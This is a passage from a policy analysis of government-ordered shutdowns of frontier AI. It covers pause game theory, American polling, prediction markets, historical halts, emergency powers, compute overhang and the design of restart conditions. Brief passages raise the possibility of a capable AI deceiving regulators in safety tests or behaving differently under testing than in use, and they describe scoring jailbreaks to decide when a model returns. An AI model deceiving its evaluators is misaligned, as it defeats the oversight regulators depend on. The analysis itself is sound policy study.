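These results depend on the strong assumptions that the two countries are evenly matched, the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster hurts both equally. Tan argues that the cancellation would survive with more than two countries, but leaves unequal exposure to a disaster for later work. The most important assumption is that if one country holds back, the other deploys. This leaves out the possibility that both wait, which would give each 0 in the example and suit both better than racing. The model therefore gives good reason to doubt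 that countries will stop separately, but no reason to think that a joint halt would be bad for them. Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail and proposes changing the incentives instead. Developers would deposit money that they would lose if they deployed AGI without a safety certificate, and the winner would have to share the prize.

Warning shots could also matter more in the model than Tan suggests. A real accident would probably change governments' estimates of how likely AGI is to be safe, as well as how harmful a disaster would be, and the probability of safety does not cancel out as the harm does. In the example, if both governments lowered their estimate from 80% to 20%, the advantage of leading would fall from 3 to zero. Only a shocking incident would change their estimates that much, but the blackout might lower them somewhat.

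Rivalry is also a much weaker argument against an American halt of a few weeks than against one that lasts for years. A single American order could stop every American developer at once, so none would lose ground to a domestic competitor. China would keep working, but a few weeks would use up only a small part of an American lead measured in months.

### When stopping serves a country's own interest

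Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, two countries each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, but a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, which would be a catastrophe for both. A country that pauses and still wins carries no such risk. Pausing therefore makes the world safer, whereas in Tan's basic model a country that pauses only lets its rival take the same risk.

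Whether a pause is rational depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. Suppose both countries are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and both are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence. The paper's formulas then imply that a country should pause if its rival also pauses and a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. They imply that it should pause even if its rival races when that ratio is at least 8.9.

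Both countries race if the figure is below 1.6 and pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, either outcome is stable, because each country wants to do whatever the other does. A warning shot that raised the figure from 1 to 4 would therefore make a joint pause possible but not certain, since the two governments would still have to trust each other or find a way to check that the other had paused.

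The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If the countries are only moderately sure what superintelligence requires, the thresholds fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Nobody can measure that uncertainty, so the model can show that a pause might be rational, but not whether one is rational today.

The pause in the model is also mild. A country that pauses can still build superintelligence and win, and whatever it builds is certain to be safe. This is closer to careful development than to switching off data centres, which a government would find less attractive. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, such as treating each country as a single decision-maker when politicians also worry about the next election. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence.

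Both models assume that governments take the danger seriously. President Trump has dismissed it, so an incident would first have to change his mind.

### What Americans want

The public needs less convincing. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said it was developing too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Although 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

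Support for a halt depends heavily on how the question is worded. Frazier cites a Politico poll from the same month in which half of adults said AI development should be paused. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely and that they preferred to slow it down. Most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China, and many hoped for medical discoveries. People probably hear "pause" as a short break and "stop" as giving up the technology, so an official who announced a halt would do well to call it a pause and give it an end date.

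Americans have worried about AI for years. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported that in one August 2023 survey, 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. Three years later, Congress still had not restricted frontier models. Politicians know that voters can hold an opinion for years without choosing a candidate because of it.

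Data centres have become a more urgent issue for voters. About two-thirds of Americans oppose building new ones, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, and the share is higher for sites in their own community. In November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. This opposition could help pass a construction freeze like the one Sanders has proposed. It is weaker evidence of support for a shutdown, because people who block a data centre avoid its noise, water use and effect on electricity bills but can still use chatbots that run elsewhere.

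Campaigners are trying to turn this unease into support for a halt. In early December a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign to stop all frontier AI development, with a budget of at least $1 million, according to the Associated Press. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. He expects resistance to regulation to collapse suddenly once it starts to weaken.

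The group's model is the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, which is a mixed precedent. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982, polls showed roughly 70% support for a freeze, and in 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in favour. The government did not freeze its arsenal, and in 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed a freeze, won re-election with 49 states. Reagan later agreed with the Soviet Union to destroy a whole class of missiles, and the movement may have made that easier. Aroneanu's group could similarly help to win an audit law or a treaty without getting a halt.

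### Whether support would last

None of these polls measured how people would feel about a halt once they had begun to lose something because of it. CBS News came closest by asking about competition with China and medical benefits, but it did not ask whether people would give up the AI tools they use at work. Such losses would be widespread. In the poll reported by The Pulse of NH, 57% said AI was bad for society and 50% said it was good for them personally, so at least some people must have said both.

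Support for a shutdown would probably be highest in the first days after an incident, when victims were in the news and few people had yet been affected by losing AI tools. After that, support would depend on who was losing out from the shutdown. A halt to new models, like the ban on new offshore oil leases, would cause losses that few people noticed at first. If officials also switched off existing models, people would feel the loss within days, and many would complain to their representatives.

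Investors would complain even sooner. In October, CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* reported that Anthropic's planned stock market listing could value the company at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. Many ordinary pension funds would end up holding shares in a company of that size, so an order against it would reduce the savings of people who have never used Claude. According to the Associated Press, Trump sees the AI industry as driving the stock market and as necessary for competing with China. Investors' objections would be weaker after a market crash, because AI shares would already have fallen.

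Trump opposes limits on AI, but judging by Fable 5 and the 737 MAX, he seems willing to stop a particular product when the danger is easy to explain. A halt on the whole industry would contradict what he has told voters and investors for years, and he could veto a bill that imposed one. Republican voters might change his mind. About half of them already think AI is developing too fast, compared with three-quarters of Democrats, and a blackout in Republican states would probably raise the Republican share.

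### Forecasts and prediction markets

No prediction market or forecasting site appears to have published odds on a government-ordered halt to frontier AI. The closest question about a government order was Polymarket's "US government bans an open source AI model in 2026?" Bettors put the chance at 17% on July 15 (Orrery, 2026). A ban on one open-weight model would be far narrower than a halt, and would probably target a Chinese product.

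Traders have also bet on companies stopping by themselves. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reports that Polymarket advertised a "40% chance Anthropic pauses AI training by end of month" on October 10. In June, traders on Kalshi, another betting exchange, gave a 13% chance that xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI would "pause any AI research training or development for safety reasons before Jan 1, 2027", a question listed in Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. That price now looks much too low, given Anthropic's decision to delay its next main training run.

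Two questions on Manifold, where people bet with play money, concern new laws. In May 2026, bettors on *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* put the chance of one in 2026 at 26%. A statute or order counts if it imposes at least one new safety requirement on private AI companies, even just a duty to report incidents. Trump's June order probably doesn't qualify, because its testing scheme is voluntary. An older question, *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions*, was about limits on large training runs by January 1, 2025, and resolved to "no".

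## Would a shutdown be temporary?

An order against one AI model would probably end within weeks or months, because the developer, its customers and foreign competition would all push for its return. A freeze on future models or new data centres could last for years. Earlier halts varied from two days to forever:

| Halt | Announced length | Actual length | Return condition | Rules left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
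| US airspace, 2001 | Until at least the next afternoon | 2 days | Stricter security at each airport | Passenger checks, flight limits around Washington |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | None | 18 days | None published | Early government access to new models |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | None | About 4 weeks | A list of changes | Age check, fuller privacy notice |
| DC-10, 1979 | None | 37 days | Proof that the plane met safety standards | Repeated inspections |
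| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | None | About 7 months | A safe way to contain the work | Graded containment |
| Deepwater drilling, 2010 | 6 months | 4½ months officially, 9 in practice | End date, then proof that companies could contain a blowout | Containment equipment |
| Bird flu experiments, 2012 | 60 days | About 1 year | None at first, later national safety rules | Funding rules |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | None | 20 months | FAA approval of the redesign | New pilot training |
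| Virus research funding, 2014 | Until a policy expected in 2015 | 3 years 2 months | The new policy | Expert review of risky proposals |
| Virus research funding, 2025 | Until a policy due in 120 days | At least 16 months | The policy, then agency guidance and a review body | Permanent refusal to fund some work |
| New offshore oil leases, 1981 | 1 year at a time | 27 years | Congress declining to renew the ban | None |
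| Japanese reactors, 2011 | None | 18 of 33 usable reactors still shut | Regulator's approval and local consent | Stricter safety standards |
| Cruise robotaxis, 2023 | None | Permanent | Steps set by the regulator | None |
| Older German reactors, 2011 | 3 months | Permanent | End date | A law closing all reactors |

Seven of these halts began with a set or expected end date, and all seven overran it. The other seven were open-ended, but they did not always last longer, and five ended within two years. The length of a halt seems to depend more on who can meet the conditions for restarting. Airports, OpenAI and Boeing could do the necessary work themselves and ask to restart. Virologists had to wait for officials to write a policy, and Japanese utilities needed the consent of local politicians. Cruise is an exception, because it had a way to restart but its owner gave up.

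The fourteen cases are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate probabilities. People remember them because they were dramatic, and historians rarely write about brief closures, such as an inspector shutting a factory for a week. Campaigners also pick cases that suit their argument. *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, reports that one participant, Matthew Barnett, warned that a pause could become permanent, citing the ban on above-ground nuclear tests and bans on genetic engineering. Only three of the fourteen halts involved AI, and each stopped a single company's products.

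### The ratchet effect

The economist Robert Higgs made the best-known argument that emergency measures outlive emergencies. According to a summary by the Independent Institute, his *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) argued that a series of national crises wore down the traditional barriers to the growth of American government and had lasting effects. In this "ratchet effect", people accept higher taxes and more intervention during a war or depression. By the time it ends they are used to both, and those who benefit defend them, so government shrinks only part of the way back. *Post-WWII Redistribution in the US* (Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano, 2024) reports that federal taxes rose from 9.8% of American economic output in 1941 to 17.3% in 1943, and were still 14.7% in 1946.

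The economist Tyler Cowen objects that Sweden stayed out of both world wars, had a fairly mild depression and still acquired one of the largest governments in the developed world. Bryan Caplan answered in a 2014 Econlib post that Sweden went through the wartime crisis even though it didn't fight. The Second World War raised the government's share of the Swedish economy by 25 percentage points, compared with 35 in the United States. Cowen replied that the war had not moved Sweden off its long-run trend, which contradicts Higgs.

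Cowen's doubts have some support in the data on spending. Once researchers allow for the cost of the wars themselves, American federal spending since 1800 shows clear ratchets only around the First World War and the Great Depression. Granese and colleagues also find a ratchet in welfare payments after 1945, but it depends heavily on whether the economy was booming. Higgs has always said that spending is only part of the ratchet effect. In History News Network's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, he complains that economists neglect the government's scope and power because there is no convenient data on them.

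If Higgs is right, officials who gain the power to switch off AI models will keep it, but the models won't necessarily stay off. After the September 11 attacks, the FAA kept its new controls over the airspace around Washington for decades, but most airliners were flying again within days.

### How long American emergencies last

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president who declares an emergency gains access to powers in 137 legal provisions, as Goitein (2025) explains in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*. The emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents usually do. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. At least 44 of those emergencies had been renewed and were still in effect, and 24 of those had lasted more than eleven years. The oldest,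 which concerns Iran, dates from November 1979. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number of active emergencies at 48. The Brennan Center calculated an average length of 9.6 years when presidents had made only 62 declarations.

One of these emergencies keeps export controls in force. President George W. Bush declared it in August 2001, when the previous export law was about to lapse. Congress passed a permanent export law in 2018, the one Commerce used against Anthropic, but President Trump still renewed the emergency in August 2025.

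A domestic shutdown would probably be shorter than these figures suggest. Most of the long emergencies impose sanctions on foreigners, who can't vote and rarely have anyone in Congress to defend them. Emergencies that affected Americans more directly have often been shorter. One that suspended wage rules for builders after Hurricane Katrina lasted eight weeks, and Congress ended the Covid emergency after three years. The emergency declared after September 11 is still in force, but presidents have used it largely to manage the armed forces.

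### Why officials might leave a model off

A shutdown order that sets no conditions for restoring the model continues until somebody decides to end it. Officials who restore a model will get the blame if it does harm the following week. If they leave it off, thousands of customers lose out, but few of them can show what they would have achieved with it. Waiting is therefore often safer for the officials, even when it is worse for the country. The AI Kill Switch Act, which sets no end date, would put the homeland security secretary in this position.

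Officials may also demand evidence that no developer can supply. Boeing could explain what had gone wrong with the 737 MAX and show that the new software prevented it. An AI developer may be able to show only that its model behaved well in tests. To be 95% sure that a model fails dangerously in fewer than one task in a million, testers would have to run about three million tasks without a dangerous failure, assuming failures are independent. A model that failed once per million tasks on average would have about a 5% chance of passing them all.

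A developer could run three million automated tests, but a failure rate of one in a million would still mean 1,000 dangerous failures a day if a billion people each gave the model one task daily. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave the same way in both. *Pause For Thought* raises the possibility that a very capable AI would trick regulators into thinking it is safe. More tests of the same kind would not expose such deception.

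The length of a halt therefore depends heavily on how much proof officials want. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, does not think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. If officials demanded that level of confidence before restoring an ordinary chatbot, it might never return. In June 2026, however, officials accepted a filter that blocked one known technique more than 99% of the time.

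### The pressure to restart

A developer that takes in $100 million a day would lose $1.8 billion if all its models were offline for 18 days, and about $18 billion over six months. Anthropic now also has public shareholders to satisfy, having joined Nasdaq on November 19 after raising $81.3 billion, according to UA.News. It warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue, as the critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out.

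Customers would add to the pressure, most of all during an industry-wide halt, when they could not switch to a competitor.

Lawsuits are a less reliable way to end a halt. A judge blocked the 2010 drilling moratorium in less than four weeks, but the owner of Germany's Biblis plant waited almost two years for a ruling. American judges also tend to defer to officials on national security. A lawsuit can still help a company even if it never wins in court, because officials who doubt their legal position have a reason to settle. That may have happened in June, when a customer sued a week before Commerce withdrew its controls.

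Foreign competition roughly limits how long one country can stop alone. Some participants in the 2023 debate favoured a "surgical pause", in which the leading country stops just before it would build dangerous AI and resumes just before a rival catches up. If China were two years behind, the United States could stop for almost two years. But nobody knows the gap that precisely, and a developer can use up its lead quickly. Anthropic held back an earlier Mythos model from February to June 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*.

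Lifland wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, mainly to gain time and persuade China to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development, as slowly as it could without losing the race. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

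Open-weight models weaken the case for keeping a closed model offline, because withdrawing it protects hardly anyone once people can download an equally capable one. When Anthropic repeated the Amazon exercise, Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company known for releasing its weights, was one of the models that matched Fable 5. The government therefore gained little security by keeping the ability tested in that exercise off the market. A substitute for everything Fable 5 could do would have taken longer to appear.

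### Compute overhang

Opponents of pauses argue that a halt also increases the danger once it ends. While large training runs are stopped, researchers keep finding more efficient methods and factories keep making chips. When training resumes, developers can use all this unused capacity, called a compute overhang, at once.

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability falls about sixfold each year. The estimate comes from placing many models on one scale of ability, comparing their scores with the computing power used to train them, and calculating how much of the improvement came from better software. At that rate, the gain after *m* months is 6<sup>*m*/12</sup>, so the same chips could do the work of about 2.4 times as many after six months and 36 times as many after two years.

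New chips would add to this. If a developer's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent worldwide rate, it would be about 1.6 times as large after six months. These effects multiply, and the size of the overhang depends on what the order stops. The figures below compare a developer's effective training capacity before and after a six-month halt.

| Research during the halt | No new chips | Chips keep arriving |
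|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 2.4 times | 3.9 times |
| Half speed | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
| Stopped | No change | 1.6 times |

The sixfold estimate is uncertain. The *Rosetta Stone* paper (2025) describes it as higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older figure of threefold a year. It calculates a rate of 16- to 60-fold a year for catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability. Over six months, these rates would give a total gain of 1.7- to 7.7-fold. The 2025 figures may also be too low for today's laboratories, given the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic.

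A large overhang would be dangerous because developers would make up the lost progress in one step. Normally they build several intermediate models, and people discover the faults in each before a much stronger one arrives. Even a large overhang would not put developers further ahead than if they had never stopped.

Supporters of a halt reply that restricting compute slows research too, because researchers test ideas by training models. In 2023, *Pause For Thought* suggested that a pause would slow the development of better methods only "very slightly". Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, suggest a much larger effect. They study AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. They combine this record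 with a model in which spending on compute also produces better methods, and conclude that the time horizon grows in proportion to compute.

This supports the reply, but not conclusively. The model doesn't allow for the possibility that AI could keep improving its own software without more chips. Because compute and ability rose together throughout the period, we also can't tell from the record what would happen to one if the other stopped rising.

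Anthropic's present delay provides some more direct evidence. Amodei expects the company's continuing smaller-scale research to make up some of the lost time, but by no means all. His estimate is for a delay of weeks and might not hold for a longer one. AI also does some of the research now. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, says it is speeding up the company's work but it's hard to say by how much, according to ETV Bharat. Laboratories would lose that help if an order stopped them from running their own models.

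A halt to the largest training runs alone would therefore probably leave a substantial overhang, while a halt to nearly all of a developer's computing would leave a much smaller one. Officials might find either halt hard to end if they feared the jump that would follow, but it would also become harder to enforce the longer it lasted. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> five years from now, which sixteen H100 chips could perform in about 24 days. Most participants in the 2023 debate agreed that any pause would have to be temporary, because training would eventually take too little computing to police.

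### How to write an order that ends

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless somebody renews it. It does little to limit a power if the person using it can also renew it, as the president can with national emergencies. In 2019 Congress voted to overturn Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and Congress failed to override the veto. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a proposal from a government watchdog, would make an emergency expire after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), a bill from June, would also require congressional approval. British emergency regulations already lapse after 30 days. The FRONTIER Act falls in between, because its orders expire but the commerce secretary can renew them by making new findings.

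A firm time limit can hold even when a president wants more time. In August 2025, Trump took control of Washington's police under a law that allows this for 30 days unless Congress agrees to more. Goitein reports that he threatened to declare a national emergency to keep control, although no emergency power covers the city's police. Congress did not extend the period, and his control lapsed in September. But requiring a vote to extend a shutdown does not guarantee that it will be short. Congress kept renewing its offshore leasing ban for 27 years. A time limit can also end a shutdown before a dangerous fault is fixed.

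If the condition for resuming work were set in advance, the halt would end when the problem was fixed. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on their models' capabilities. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* describes the idea as a promise by each company not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Developers would then know before they stopped what they had to do to continue.

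To decide when a withdrawn model could return, officials could adapt a scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The model might return once testers could find no jailbreak above a set score. The technique in the Amazon report would have scored low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. Since AI companies are writing the scale, the government would have to choose the passing score itself.

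Somebody independent should also decide whether the developer has met the condition. Anthropic alone will judge when its current delay can end, and *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't verify either the original training date or the new one. When a government orders a halt, the official who imposed it often decides whether to lift it, and may not want to admit it was unnecessary. A favourable report from an outside tester would make it easier for that official to restore the model and would give the company evidence to use in court. But each reviewer with a veto can also prolong the halt, as Japan's utilities discovered.

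A staged return would help with the overhang. After a six-month halt during which research continued at full speed, a regulator could let developers advance at twice their earlier pace. They would need another six months to use up the backlog, because new methods would keep arriving. Testers could examine the intermediate models during that time. Amodei wants Congress to impose a related rule in normal times, requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety research.

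### When the halt ends but the licences stay

Most of the earlier halts led to rules that outlasted them, and an AI shutdown could lead to permanent licensing or testing. In the 2023 debate, David Manheim proposed an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration. It would quickly approve small models and new uses of existing models, but examine frontier models for dangerous abilities. The government could pause development only until the agency was ready.

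Amodei's plan would create much of this system without a general halt. Developers would have to assess the risks before each training run, and government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models. A regulator could forbid the release of a model that was too dangerous. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the other proposals a speed limit meant to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

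Such a system could amount to a ban if the regulator rarely gave approval. *Pause For Thought* argues that regulators usually prevent bad things but also prevent good ones, and says that American nuclear regulators blocked all new plants for decades. The nuclear claim is exaggerated, since regulators licensed more than forty reactors in the decade after Three Mile Island. But even routine delays would slow AI development. If a developer needed each model to build the next and produced one every four months, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to seven months.

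The largest companies could tolerate that, and might welcome rules that their smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow. But if a licence required developers to be able to withdraw their models, no open-weight model could qualify, and the halt would be permanent for open-weight developers.
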